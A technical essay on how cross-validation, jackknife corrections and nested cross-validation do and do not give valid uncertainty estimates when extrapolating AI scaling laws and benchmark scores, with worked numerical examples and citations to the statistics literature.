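# Uncertainty estimates from cross-validation when extrapolating AI capability and benchmark results

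## Predicting untested AI systems, and what an error bar should cover

Researchers usually predict how well a future AI system will perform by fitting a curve to the results of existing systems and extending it beyond the last measured point. Often the curve is a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's benchmark score or its loss (the penalty for wrong predictions, which falls during training) to the model's size or the amount of computation or data used to train it. Many forecasters get their error bars from cross-validation, in which they refit the curve several times, each time leaving out part of the data, and check each refit against the part they left out. Statisticians developed this method to judge predictions about new cases of the same kind as the old ones, and a model trained with ten times more compute than any before it may not be such a case.

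Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple provide a typical example in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025). They trained language models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted a curve for each of twelve benchmarks, using only runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs (floating-point operations, the usual unit of training compute). They used the curves to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions missed by 2.0 percentage points on average, but by 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, and by 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The average describes the method's overall accuracy well enough, but it would have been a poor error bar for the GSM8K prediction. Krajewski and colleagues note that they emphasise mean errors rather than calibrated prediction intervals.

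### Cross-validation on six models

Suppose a developer has trained six models with 10¹⁹, 10¹⁹·⁵, 10²⁰, 10²⁰·⁵, 10²¹ and 10²¹·⁵ FLOPs, each with about 3.2 times the compute of the one before. On a benchmark of 2,000 questions, they score 20, 27, 31, 40, 44 and 51%. A straight line fitted to score against the logarithm of compute rises 6.1 points per step. Two steps past the last model, at ten times the largest compute, it predicts a score of 63.1%.

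K-fold cross-validation, here with K = 3, runs like this:

1. Split the six models at random into three folds of two.
2. Set one fold aside and fit the line to the other four models.
3. Predict the two absent scores and record how far each prediction misses.
4. Put the fold back, set the next one aside, and repeat until every model has had its turn.
5. Average the six misses.

In the notation of *Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2021), the error for model *i* is $e_i = \ell(\hat f(x_i, \hat\theta^{(-k)}), y_i)$, where $\hat\theta^{(-k)}$ are the parameters fitted without the fold *k* that contains model *i*, and $\ell$ is the analyst's chosen measure of error (here, absolute error). The cross-validation estimate is the mean, $\bar e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i$. The developer normally makes the forecast itself from the line fitted to all six models.

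One random split gives these results, in percentage points:

| Models left out | Their misses | Average miss in the fold | Refitted line at ten times the largest compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 0.05, 1.75 | 0.90 | 62.65 |
| 2 and 6 | 1.00, 0.20 | 0.60 | 63.20 |
| 3 and 5 | 1.95, 1.36 | 1.65 | 63.97 |

### Three numbers with one name

Forecasters report at least three different figures from such a table as "the cross-validation uncertainty". The spread of fold predictions is the standard deviation of the last column, 0.7 points. The spread of fold errors is the standard deviation of the three fold averages, 0.5 points. The average held-out error is 1.05 points, and people often put it after a plus-or-minus sign. People probably mix up the three figures because they are all in percentage points and look natural beside "63.1%".

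Of these, only the spread of fold predictions is calculated at the new point. It measures how much the forecast changes when a third of the data is left out. Any two of the refits share half of their training data, so the spread needs a correction for that overlap even as a measure of sampling error.

The spread of fold errors measures only how much the error varies from fold to fold. If every fold missed by exactly ten points, the spread would be zero, and using it as an error bar would imply perfect certainty in a curve that is ten points off. The spread can help an analyst judge how precisely the average error is known, but even this needs care. *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (2020) points out that the error estimates from different folds are seldom independent, because the training sets overlap. *Skaling* (2026) reports a related kind of figure. It fits a scaling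 law to low-compute training runs and tests it on 112 high-compute ones, with an average error of 0.60 ± 0.27%. The 0.27 applies to that average and is not the half-width of an interval around any one predicted loss.

The average held-out error is the most useful of the three, provided the new point resembles the old ones. Bates and colleagues include that condition in their definition of prediction error, which assumes that the test point is an independent draw from the same distribution as the training data. They also proved that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of lines fitted to many other data sets from the same population better than it estimates the error of the particular line the analyst has fitted. Neither quantity describes the error at a point beyond the range of the data. How much this matters varies. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal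 Pretraining* (2026) fitted a law to small models and found a typical error of 0.048 in the logarithm of the loss on the fitted data, against 0.079 on larger models outside the fit. The paper fairly concludes that the law "transfers cleanly" across a tenfold range of model size, but an error bar based on the fitted points would have been about 40% too short for the larger models.

### Where the error comes from

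At least five things can separate the forecast of 63.1% from the score that the new model eventually gets.

- Noise in the new measurement. If each of the 2,000 answers were an independent draw with a 63% chance of success, the score would vary by about 1.1 points (one standard deviation) from that alone. Training the same model again from a different random start would add more.
- Sampling error in the fitted parameters. Six noisy scores do not pin down a slope. In the example the slope has a standard error of 0.27 points per step, and the target lies 4.5 steps from the middle of the data, so uncertainty about the slope contributes 1.2 points. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, describe the same effect for power laws: uncertainty in the exponent grows into forecast uncertainty in proportion to the logarithmic distance from the measured range.
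- Several fits of nearly equal quality. Krajewski and colleagues use the formula $-\log Q = A/C^{\alpha}$, where *Q* is accuracy and *C* is compute. Fitted to the six invented scores, it leaves residuals as small as the straight line's (0.93 points in both cases) and predicts 61.9%, not 63.1%. At a hundred times the largest compute the two curves give 71.1% and 75.4%.
- Misspecification, which means that the assumed form cannot match the truth whatever its parameters. The straight line reaches 100% at 10,000 times the largest compute and then keeps rising, so it must be wrong somewhere. The data cannot show where.
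- Distribution shift. The new model may come from a different population than the old ones, with other training data, another architecture or another way of eliciting answers.

The choice between near-equal fits matters in practice. Krajewski and colleagues compared their formula with a more flexible curve that allows for a bend. The flexible curve fitted the training runs more closely (a typical residual of 0.7 points against 1.1) but predicted the larger models less well (an average miss of 2.0 points against 1.5). On LAMBADA, however, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the flexible curve missed by 0.4 points and the simpler formula by 2.6.

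### Noise, variance and squared bias

Statisticians sort these errors with a standard identity. Let the new score be $Y_* = f(x_*) + \varepsilon$, where *f* is the true relationship, $x_*$ the new compute level and $\varepsilon$ noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\hat f$ be the fitted curve, which would come out differently with a different set of training runs. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y_* - \hat f(x_*))^2\big] = \sigma^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big(\hat f(x_*)\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}[\hat f(x_*)] - f(x_*)\big)^2 .$$

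The terms on the right are the noise, the forecast's variance and its squared bias. To derive the identity, we write the error as $\varepsilon$ plus the distance $f(x_*) - \hat f(x_*)$. The cross term vanishes because the new noise is independent of the old fit, which leaves $\sigma^2$ plus the expected squared distance. Zhao and Ren use this step to separate noise from distance to the true function. We then add and subtract the average forecast $\mathbb{E}[\hat f(x_*)]$ inside the distance. The new cross term also vanishes, since a forecast deviates from its own average by zero on average, and the expected squared distance splits into variance and squared bias.

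Parameter error contributes to the variance, and misspecification contributes to the bias. When several curves fit about equally well, the uncertainty about which to use is partly variance if the forecaster lets the data pick the form and different data would have led to a different choice. It is all bias if the forecaster settles on a straight line beforehand.

Suppose the formula with 61.9% were true and the developer used the straight line. At ten times the largest compute, the noise term is about 1.3, the variance 1.7 and the squared bias 1.6, in squared percentage points. Their sum is 4.6, so the typical error is 2.1 points, three times the spread of fold predictions. At a hundred times the largest compute, the squared bias alone is 18.5 and the typical error is 4.8 points, while the spread of fold predictions rises only from 0.7 to 0.8. All three refits are straight lines with nearly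 the same bias, so the bias largely cancels when they are compared with each other.

### Coverage, and two kinds of interval

An error bar should contain the true value as often as its stated level implies. The share of intervals that contain the true value is their coverage, and 90% intervals are calibrated if their coverage is 90%. Judging this takes many forecasts. In one case from *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), a test of language models as forecasters of training runs, Claude Opus 5 had data from the first fifth of a run and gave 80% intervals for eight targets in the rest of it. All eight targets fell inside their intervals. Perfectly calibrated intervals would achieve this about 17% of the time if the targets were independent (0.8⁸), and probably more often for targets from a single run, because their forecasts tend to hit or miss together. The result is therefore compatible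 with both good calibration and intervals that are too wide.

Intervals can be much too narrow even without extrapolation. In a simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 candidate predictors, Bates and colleagues used cross-validation to build the usual 90% intervals for prediction error. The intervals missed the true error 31% of the time, rather than the intended 10%, and needed to be about 1.6 times wider.

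A confidence interval is meant to contain a fixed quantity, such as the height of the true curve at the new compute level, while a prediction interval is meant to contain the new score itself, including its noise, and is therefore wider. For the six invented models, textbook regression formulas give a 90% confidence interval of 60.4 to 65.9% and a 90% prediction interval of 59.5 to 66.8%. Both assume that a straight line is correct. At a hundred times the largest compute, the confidence interval is 71.5 to 79.3%, which excludes the rival formula's 71.1%. Zhao and Ren similarly warn that their own widening error band is conditional on the power law and on a fixed minimum loss.

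### Exchangeability and two kinds of shift

Cross-validation treats each left-out model as a stand-in for the new one. This assumes that the observations are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability, with the new one included, doesn't depend on their order. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, and methods such as conformal prediction, which sets an interval's width from held-out errors, rely on exchangeability for their guarantees. The assumption fails in the example because the developer chose the new model for having the most compute. If it were exchangeable with the six old models, it would have a one-in-seven chance of having the most.

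That choice changes the inputs but may not change how the outcome depends on them. Statisticians call this covariate shift, where the distribution of *x* differs between old and new cases but the distribution of *y* for a given *x* stays the same. When the two ranges of *x* overlap, an analyst can correct for the shift by giving more weight to old points that resemble the new ones. At ten times the largest compute in the old data, there are no such points, so the forecast depends on the assumed curve.

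In the other kind of shift, the relationship between compute and score changes. Krajewski and colleagues saw this when they replaced their mixture of web text, code and mathematics with C4, a data set of web text. Models trained on C4 still improved smoothly with compute on general questions, but stayed at chance on code and mathematics. No curve fitted to the original mixture would have predicted that, however good the fit. Milder changes can be harder to notice. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) found that switching to a more educational selection of web text improved benchmark performance by a constant factor, whereas a design in which the model grows during training changed the exponent, so its advantage widened with scale. Small runs show nearly the full effect of a constant factor, but a changed exponent may look like noise in them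 and still dominate at larger scales.

### Who relies on these forecasts

Developers use forecasts to plan training runs that they can afford only once. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) frames the practical question as what performance one can expect "with high probability" from a given compute budget. This is hard to answer because models with similar compute differ widely on reasoning and instruction following. Loss is easier to predict. Marin's *About Delphi*, which describes an open suite of models, reports a forecast that the team registered in advance for a run of 10²³ FLOPs. The forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss and used 300 times less compute than the run. That is impressive, but one accurate forecast cannot establish the coverage of an interval.

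A comment under the LessWrong post *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* quotes Anthropic's check of Claude Opus 4.7 against a trend line fitted to eight earlier models. The new model scored about 1.0 point above the line on the company's capability index, or roughly four weeks of progress at the fitted slope, and Anthropic judged this to be within the error bars. Evaluators checking whether a new model is on trend should use a prediction interval, because individual models vary around the line. With too narrow a band, the same result would have looked like an acceleration.

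Forecasters of AI progress work directly with its rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. That interval describes the rate over a period already measured, so forecasting next year's systems also requires assuming that the rate will hold.

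## What the spread of fold predictions measures

In the six-model example, the spread of fold predictions was 0.7 points. Such a spread is usually smaller than the standard error of the forecast, which is how much the forecast would vary if the developer trained six new models and fitted the line again. This is because the cross-validation refits share much of their data and therefore much of their error. When the forecast is a plain average, we can calculate the shortfall exactly.

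### Why overlapping refits agree too closely

Take *n* independent measurements, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and split them into *K* equal folds. Let $m_k$ be the mean of fold *k* and *m* the mean of everything. The mean without fold *k* is

$$m_{(-k)} = \frac{Km - m_k}{K-1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m_{(-k)} - m = -\frac{m_k - m}{K-1}.$$

Leaving out a high fold lowers the mean, but only by 1/(*K* − 1) of the distance between that fold and the overall mean. With ten folds, leaving out a fold that lies nine points above the overall mean lowers the refit by one point.

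The variance we want is that of the overall mean, $V = \sigma^2/n$. Each fold mean rests on *n*/*K* measurements and has variance *KV*, so the sample variance of the *K* fold means is *KV* on average. The refits vary by a factor of *K* − 1 less than the fold means do, which makes their sample variance $S^2$ equal to $KV/(K-1)^2$ on average. Turned round, this gives the correction for overlap:

$$V = \frac{(K-1)^2}{K}\,\mathbb{E}[S^2].$$

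*The Jackknife Estimation Method* (2016) applies the same algebra to folds of a single observation. Leaving out $x_i$ shifts the mean by $(\bar{x} - x_i)/(n-1)$, and the derivation gives exactly the textbook variance of a mean.

| Folds | Training data that two refits share | Multiply the variance by | Multiply the standard deviation by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 75% | 3.2 | 1.8 |
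| 10 | 89% | 8.1 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 95% | 18.1 | 4.2 |

These factors apply when $S^2$ has the usual divisor of *K* − 1. Some software divides by *K* by default, and the variance factor is then *K* − 1.

The table also shows why the raw spread shrinks as the number of folds grows. The refits agree more closely with twenty folds than with five, even though the data and the forecast are the same.

Some analysts divide the spread by $\sqrt{K}$, as one does to get the standard error of an average of *K* independent measurements. But the refits are not independent, and with equal folds their average is exactly the mean of the full data, so averaging them removes no error. The raw standard deviation is already too small by a factor of $(K-1)/\sqrt{K}$, and dividing it by $\sqrt{K}$ makes it too small by a factor of *K* − 1, or nine with ten folds.

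### The grouped jackknife

Statisticians have used this correction for a long time under another name. The jackknife recomputes an estimate with one observation left out at a time. Maurice Quenouille proposed it in 1949 as a way to reduce bias, and John Tukey later suggested using it for standard errors. The grouped version leaves out a whole group at a time, exactly as *K*-fold cross-validation does. For a forecast at a new point $x_*$ it estimates the variance as

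$$\widehat{V}_J = \frac{K-1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\hat f_{(-k)}(x_*) - \bar f(x_*)\big)^2,$$

where $\hat f_{(-k)}$ is the curve fitted without fold *k* and $\bar f$ is the average of the *K* curves. The sum equals $(K-1)S^2$, so this is the same factor of $(K-1)^2/K$. Anyone who has run cross-validation already has the refitted curves and only needs to evaluate them at the new point.

Official statisticians use the method routinely. *Using the Delete-a-Group Jackknife Variance Estimator in NASS Surveys* (Kott, 1998) describes how the US National Agricultural Statistics Service divides each survey sample into 15 groups and multiplies the sum of squared deviations by 14/15. Because 15 groups give only a rough estimate of the variance, Kott replaces the normal distribution with Student's *t* with 14 degrees of freedom, which makes a 95% interval about 10% wider. The same adjustment widens the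 interval by 15% with ten folds and 42% with five, and more than doubles it with three.

Such estimates can be rough. In the six-model example, correcting the spread for three folds gives 0.8 points, while the textbook formula gives a standard error of 1.3. If the developer repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh noise and the same folds, the corrected figure would typically be about 1.4. It is low here because the three refits happened to lie close together, which is a risk with so few.

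The derivation above was for a mean. A fitted curve is more complicated, but many estimators change almost as a mean does when one point is left out. *Refined Inference for Asymptotically Linear Estimators with Non-Negligible Second-Order Remainders* (2026) expresses the change in the estimate from leaving out observation *i* as that observation's influence (measured from the average influence) divided by *n* − 1, plus a remainder. When the remainder is small, the correction for overlap works as it does for a mean.

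### A straight line with ten points

Suppose an analyst has ten measurements at *x* = 1, 2, …, 10, where each step might multiply training compute by a fixed factor. The measurements follow a straight line plus independent noise with standard deviation *s*. The analyst fits a line by least squares and wants a forecast at $x_* = 15$, five steps beyond the last point.

We can write the forecast as $\bar y + \hat b\,(x_* - \bar x)$, the height of the line at the centre of the data plus the slope times the distance from the centre. The height has variance $s^2/n$ and the slope has variance $s^2/S_{xx}$, where $S_{xx} = \sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2$. The two errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

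$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat f(x_*)\big) = s^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_* - \bar x)^2}{S_{xx}}\right).$$

Here $\bar x = 5.5$ and $S_{xx} = 82.5$. At *x* = 15 the bracket is 0.1 + 90.25/82.5 = 1.194, so the standard error is $\sqrt{1.194}\,s = 1.09s$. At the centre the bracket is 0.1 and the standard error is 0.32*s*. Far from the data the first term hardly matters, and the standard error grows by about 0.11*s* with each further unit of *x*.

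This describes the error in the line. The formula for a new measurement differs only by one extra noise variance (Penn State course notes, *Prediction Interval for a New Response*). The standard deviation of the new measurement around the forecast is therefore $s\sqrt{2.194}$, or 1.48*s*.

To see what leave-one-out cross-validation would report, we need to know how far the forecast moves when one point goes. Since least squares is linear in the measurements, the forecast is a weighted sum of them, with weights

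$$h_i(x_*) = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_* - \bar x)(x_i - \bar x)}{S_{xx}}.$$

Leaving out point *i* moves the forecast by $h_i(x_*)\,e_i/(1 - h_{ii})$, where $e_i$ is the point's residual in the full fit and $h_{ii}$ is its weight in the fitted value at its own position. This is the one-point case of an identity that MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2023) prove for leaving out whole groups in *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference*. The residual has variance $s^2(1 - h_{ii})$, so the mean squared shift is $s^2 h_i(x_*)^2/(1 - h_{ii})$. Combining the ten shifts gives the spreads below, which are root-mean-square values over many repetitions, in units of *s*.

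| | Centre (*x* = 5.5) | Last point (*x* = 10) | Forecast (*x* = 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True standard error of the line | 0.32 | 0.59 | 1.09 |
| Raw leave-one-out spread | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Raw spread divided by √10 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Spread corrected for overlap | 0.34 | 0.65 | 1.22 |
| Standard deviation of a new measurement | 1.05 | 1.16 | 1.48 |

The raw spread grows with distance roughly in proportion to the true standard error, so it is a fair way to compare the stability of forecasts. But it is too small by a factor of about 2.5 throughout. A nominal 90% interval of 1.645 raw spreads either side of the forecast would contain the new measurement at *x* = 15 little more than a third of the time. The corrected spread is about 12% too large at *x* = 15 because of the outermost measurements.

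### The outermost points and the choice of folds

In the forecast for *x* = 15, the first measurement has a weight of −0.42, those around *x* = 5 have weights near zero, and the last has a weight of 0.62. Leaving out the point at *x* = 10 typically moves the forecast by 0.76*s*, compared with 0.04*s* for the point at *x* = 5. The points at *x* = 9 and *x* = 10 together account for more than half of the total squared movement.

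*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) derives the same weights for scaling laws. If the minimum achievable loss is known, a power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes. With four equally spaced model sizes and a forecast one step ahead, the weights are −½, 0, ½ and 1. An error in the largest model's measured loss therefore passes into the forecast in full, while an error at the second-smallest size has no effect. The paper recommends a few well-separated sizes over many nearby ones. In the ten-point example, taking five measurements at *x* = 1 and five at *x* = 10 would cut the standard error at 15 from 1.09*s* to 0.74*s*, but there would be no points in between to show whether the trend curves.

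The minimum loss is seldom known in practice, which makes extrapolation harder. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to separate samples, each based on 128 training runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed well near the data but diverged at larger sizes, mostly because their estimates of the minimum loss differed greatly. Since the fits shared no runs, their spread shows sampling error directly, without a correction for overlap. Few developers can afford to repeat their experiments like this, so they refit on parts of one data set instead.

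Because the outermost points matter so much, the spread depends on how the analyst assigns points to folds. Here are three ways to split the ten points into five pairs, with the typical spread at *x* = 15 in units of *s* (the true standard error is 1.09):

| Pairs left out | Raw spread | Corrected spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 6, 2 and 7, 3 and 8, 4 and 9, 5 and 10 | 0.64 | 1.14 |
| 1 and 10, 2 and 9, 3 and 8, 4 and 7, 5 and 6 | 0.69 | 1.23 |
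| 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, 7 and 8, 9 and 10 | 0.80 | 1.43 |

The interleaved split in the top row comes closest to the truth. Kott assigns survey units to groups this way, listing them in order and placing the first, sixteenth and thirty-first in one group, the second, seventeenth and thirty-second in the next, and so on. MacKinnon and colleagues explain that using the factor (*K* − 1)/*K* implicitly assumes groups of equal size and perfect balance. Groups made of neighbouring pairs are far from balanced. A line fitted without the points at 9 and 10 has to extrapolate seven steps past its last point instead of five, and its standard error at *x* = 15 is 1.66*s*, so its deviation from the other refits exaggerates the uncertainty of the full fit.

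*Jackknife Standard Errors for Clustered Regression* (Hansen, 2025) shows that this upward error is general. The jackknife overestimates most when the fits without a group are much less precise than the full fit, as happens when a few points dominate. Overestimating a standard error is safer than underestimating it, and Hansen proves that the jackknife variance is never too small on average, whatever the group sizes and the spacing of the points, if it measures deviations from the full fit rather than from the average refit and drops the factor (*K* − 1)/*K*. If the analyst keeps the factor, the expected variance can be too low by up to 1/*K*, or 20% with five folds, even when every refit is possible. *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (2026) finds that the bias relative to the true variance is of order one over the number of groups. In the ten-point example,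 the corrected variance is 25% too high with leave-one-out and 72% too high with neighbouring pairs.

Dominant points also make the estimate less reliable than one would expect from the number of folds. *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022) warns that any data set in which a few groups have high leverage or influence "should be worrying". Hansen's formula for the effective degrees of freedom gives about 3.8 for the leave-one-out forecast at *x* = 15, not the nine one would expect from ten refits. A 95% interval for the line should therefore extend nearly 3 standard errors on each side, rather than the 1.96 used with a normal distribution. Hansen's method also rescales the standard error to remove the expected overshoot.

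### A bend beyond the last point

Now suppose that the true line bends just after the last measurement, so that each unit of *x* beyond *x* = 10 adds *s* less than before. This might happen if a benchmark's remaining questions were harder than the rest. At *x* = 15 the true curve is 5*s* below the extended line.

All ten measurements come from before the bend, so the bend doesn't affect them or anything the analyst calculates from them, including the refits, the raw spread and the corrected spread. The corrected spread is still about 1.2*s*, while the typical error of the line has risen from 1.1*s* to 5.1*s*. Even if the analyst knew *s* exactly, the textbook 90% prediction interval would contain the new measurement only about 4% of the time.

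A larger correction factor cannot solve this. Multiplying the corrected spread by four would roughly cover this bend, but the same ten measurements are also compatible with no bend or with one ten times sharper. An analyst has to choose the factor using other information, such as knowledge of the benchmark or a record of earlier forecasts. Although forecasters of AI progress can rarely avoid extrapolation, *Prediction and Robustness*, a statistics course text, advises against it wherever possible because the data offer no evidence that a linear relationship continues outside their range.

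A bend inside the data affects the fold predictions, but their spread can still badly understate the error. Suppose the slope falls by the same amount at *x* = 8, so that the measurements at 9 and 10 are lower by *s* and 2*s*. The extended line now overshoots the truth at *x* = 15 by 5.3*s* on average. With interleaved pairs, the corrected spread rises only from 1.14*s* to 1.49*s*, because every refit includes at least one of the two low points and so all the refitted lines tilt in much the same way. With neighbouring pairs, it rises from 1.43*s* to 2.23*s*, because 9 and 10 are in the same fold and the refit without them returns to the old slope. Neighbouring pairs therefore give the clearer warning of a bend, even though they give the worst standard error when the line is correct. Neither spread is close to the actual error, and a plot of the residuals would be a better place to look for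 the bend.

The bootstrap, which refits the curve to samples drawn with replacement from the data, can't detect a bend beyond the last data point either. Real benchmark curves do bend, as later examples of different formulas that fit almost equally well will show.

### When the corrected spread is a sound standard error

The corrected spread estimates the sampling error of the forecast if the functional form is correct, the folds are independent, and the fitted curve responds smoothly to the data. With few folds, the estimate is still rough. A prediction interval must also include the noise of the new measurement. In the ten-point example, leave-one-out then gives $s\sqrt{1.22^2 + 1}$, or 1.58*s*, compared with the true 1.48*s*.

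The assumed curve has the correct form if it matches the average outcome at every *x*, including the new one. Hansen's guarantee allows noise of uneven size and almost any arrangement of points, but it requires the errors to average zero around the assumed line. Uneven tuning can break that requirement in scaling experiments. Lourie and colleagues found that 7.9% of randomly chosen training settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. With equal tuning effort at each size, the smallest models will probably end up furthest above their best achievable loss. If the excess were 3, 2, 1 and 0% at four successive sizes, the points would still lie on a straight line in logarithms, but a steeper one, and every refit would forecast the same loss at the next size, about 1% too low.

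Independence fails when models come in families that share training data and design. If ten scores come from five families of two, and both members of a family have exactly the same noise, the average score has a true standard error of 0.45$\sigma$. Leave-one-out with the full correction gives only 0.30$\sigma$, because the other member of each omitted model's family stays in the data. Leaving out whole families gives the right answer. Hansen (2025), in *Cross-Validation for Clustered Regression*, similarly recommends leaving out entire groups when using cross-validation to choose between models, because the conventional version ignores correlation within groups. MacKinnon and colleagues call it "crucial" that errors in different groups be uncorrelated. Even models from different companies may not fully meet this condition, since developers train on overlapping web data and copy each other's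 methods.

A forecast is smooth if a small change in the data changes it only slightly. Averages and least-squares lines are smooth, but medians are not. If we leave out one of ten different numbers, the median of the other nine is always the fifth or sixth smallest of the original ten, so ten refits produce only two distinct values. *A General Theory for Jackknife Variance Estimation* shows that leaving out one observation at a time gives inconsistent variance estimates for such statistics, meaning that the estimates don't settle on the right value however much data there is. Leaving out more points at a time fixes this, provided the number left out grows with the sample.

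Forecasts of the frontier of AI performance can have the same problem, because they often use only the best score at each date or compute level. Such a forecast changes only when a record holder is left out, and then it can change a lot. The problem can also arise when each refit automatically selects the better of a straight line and a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve). The forecasts may fall into two clusters, or every refit may use the same curve by a narrow margin, in which case the forecasts won't show how close the choice was.

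## What the spread of fold errors measures

Researchers often summarize cross-validation results as "error 5% ± 1% over five folds". Suppose the five folds had errors of 4, 4, 5, 6 and 6%. The mean is 5%, and the standard deviation, which measures the spread of fold errors, is 1 point. But an author might instead divide the standard deviation by √5 to estimate the standard error of the mean (0.45 points), or double that for a rough 95% interval (0.9 points). Readers can't tell from the ± sign alone which of the three figures follows it.

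The spread depends heavily on fold size. If the error is the share of wrong answers, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point across folds of 500 questions and about 3 points across folds of 50, even with the same model.

None of the three figures describes the error of a single prediction. Suppose the 5% is the average miss, in percentage points, of benchmark score forecasts, and each fold has 14 independent forecasts. If the misses follow a normal distribution, fold averages will vary by about 1 point, as reported, but a 90% interval for one new score has to extend about 10 points each way, even if the new system is much like the old ones. The ± applies to the average error on data like the sample, and it is often too small even for that.

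### Why one run cannot reveal its own variance

The usual standard error treats the held-out errors as independent. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, worked out what happens when they are not. Take *n* observations in *K* folds of *m* each, drawn independently from one population, and a fitting method that ignores their order. By symmetry, only three numbers describe how the errors $e_1, \dots, e_n$ vary together:

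- *v*, the variance of a single error;
- $\omega$, the covariance of two errors in the same fold, which arises because both come from the same fitted model;
- $\gamma$, the covariance of two errors in different folds, which arises because the training sets overlap and because each fold helps to train the models tested on the others.

The variance of the average error is the sum of all $n^2$ covariances divided by $n^2$. Each error pairs once with itself, *m* − 1 times within its fold and *n* − *m* times outside it, so

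$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{1}{n}\,v + \frac{m-1}{n}\,\omega + \frac{n-m}{n}\,\gamma .$$

Now try to estimate this from the errors of one run. Bengio and Grandvalet first show that only an estimator built from products of pairs of errors could be unbiased for every distribution. The expected product of two errors is their covariance plus $\mu^2$, where $\mu$ is the mean error. Any such estimator therefore has the expected value

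$$a(v+\mu^2) + b(\omega+\mu^2) + c(\gamma+\mu^2)$$

for some constants *a*, *b* and *c*. To match the true variance, the constants must be 1/*n*, (*m* − 1)/*n* and (*n* − *m*)/*n*, which add up to 1. But to get rid of $\mu^2$ they must add up to 0. No constants can do both, so no unbiased estimator exists. This holds for leave-one-out as well, and for two folds, where the training sets don't overlap but each one is the other's test set.

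Let *w* be the variance of one fold's average and $\gamma$ the covariance between two folds' averages. A shift common to all folds doesn't change the differences between them, so the sample variance of the fold averages is $w - \gamma$ on average. Dividing by *K* gives $(w-\gamma)/K$ as the estimated variance of the overall average. The true variance is $w/K + (K-1)\gamma/K$, which is larger by exactly $\gamma$. With five folds whose averages have a correlation of 0.2, the true standard error is 1.5 times the estimated one, and the 0.45 in the opening example should be nearly 0.7.

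The size of $\gamma$ depends on the data. Bengio and Grandvalet simulated ten-fold cross-validation of a linear regression with 30 inputs. With well-behaved data, $\gamma$ mattered a lot in small samples and little in large ones. When 5% of the observations came from a distribution with 100 times the variance, $\gamma$ contributed about as much as *v* even with 20 observations per parameter. Data on AI systems may well resemble the second case, since a few unusual models can strongly affect a fitted curve.

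The theorem does not rule out estimators that are slightly biased or that rely on additional assumptions. Statisticians have tried both kinds, but they first had to decide which error the interval should cover.

### Average error or the error of this fit

An analyst using a fitted curve wants to know the error of that curve. Bates and colleagues proved that in linear regression, cross-validation is better at estimating the average error over possible training sets than the error of the particular fitted line. If the linear model is correct and the noise is normal with constant variance, then for given inputs the fitted coefficients are independent of the residuals. The true error of the fitted line depends only on the coefficients, and the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, so the estimate is independent of the true error.

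In the six-model example, a developer whose noisy scores produced too steep a slope would therefore see no larger a cross-validation error, on average, than one whose slope was exactly right. The same reasoning applies to the line's error at ten times the largest compute, which also depends only on the coefficients. Cross-validation helps estimate the noise, and hence the typical size of such errors, but not whether this particular line's error is smaller or larger than that.

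The distinction matters most when a model has many parameters for the amount of data. Bates and colleagues find that the two targets become nearly indistinguishable as the number of observations grows and the number of parameters stays fixed. In their simulations of logistic regression, the estimate did track the fitted model's error, but only weakly.

### Nested cross-validation

The usual formula divides the variance of the individual errors by *n*, which ignores both covariances. In Bates and colleagues' simulation with 1,000 candidate predictors, only four of which had any effect, this made the result too small by a factor of 2.65, so the usual 90% intervals missed 31% of the time.

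Their remedy, nested cross-validation, measures how far a cross-validation estimate typically lies from the error on data that played no part in it:

1. Set one fold aside and run cross-validation on the other *K* − 1 folds, to get an estimate of the error.
2. Fit the model to all of those *K* − 1 folds and calculate its average error on the fold set aside.
3. Record the squared difference between the two figures.
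4. Subtract the part of that difference due to the limited size of the fold set aside, which is the variance of its errors divided by their number.
5. Repeat for every fold and for many random divisions into folds, and average the results.

The subtraction works because the errors in the fold set aside vary around the model's true error independently of the estimate from step 1. The remainder is the mean squared error of cross-validation as an estimate of the fitted model's error. This is consistent with Bengio and Grandvalet, because the procedure uses more than the errors of a single run, and its estimate is unbiased only for the slightly smaller sample that remains after setting a fold aside. Bates and colleagues rescale the result to the full sample and keep the standard error between 1 and √*K* times its usual value.

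The table gives some of their results for intervals that should miss the fitted model's error 10% of the time.

| Simulation | Usual intervals miss | Nested intervals miss | Nested width relative to usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 100 observations, 20 predictors | 18% | 8% | 1.23 |
| Sparse logistic regression, 90 observations, 1,000 predictors | 28% | 13% | 1.53 |
| Sparse logistic regression, 200 observations, 1,000 predictors | 21% | 8% | 1.66 |
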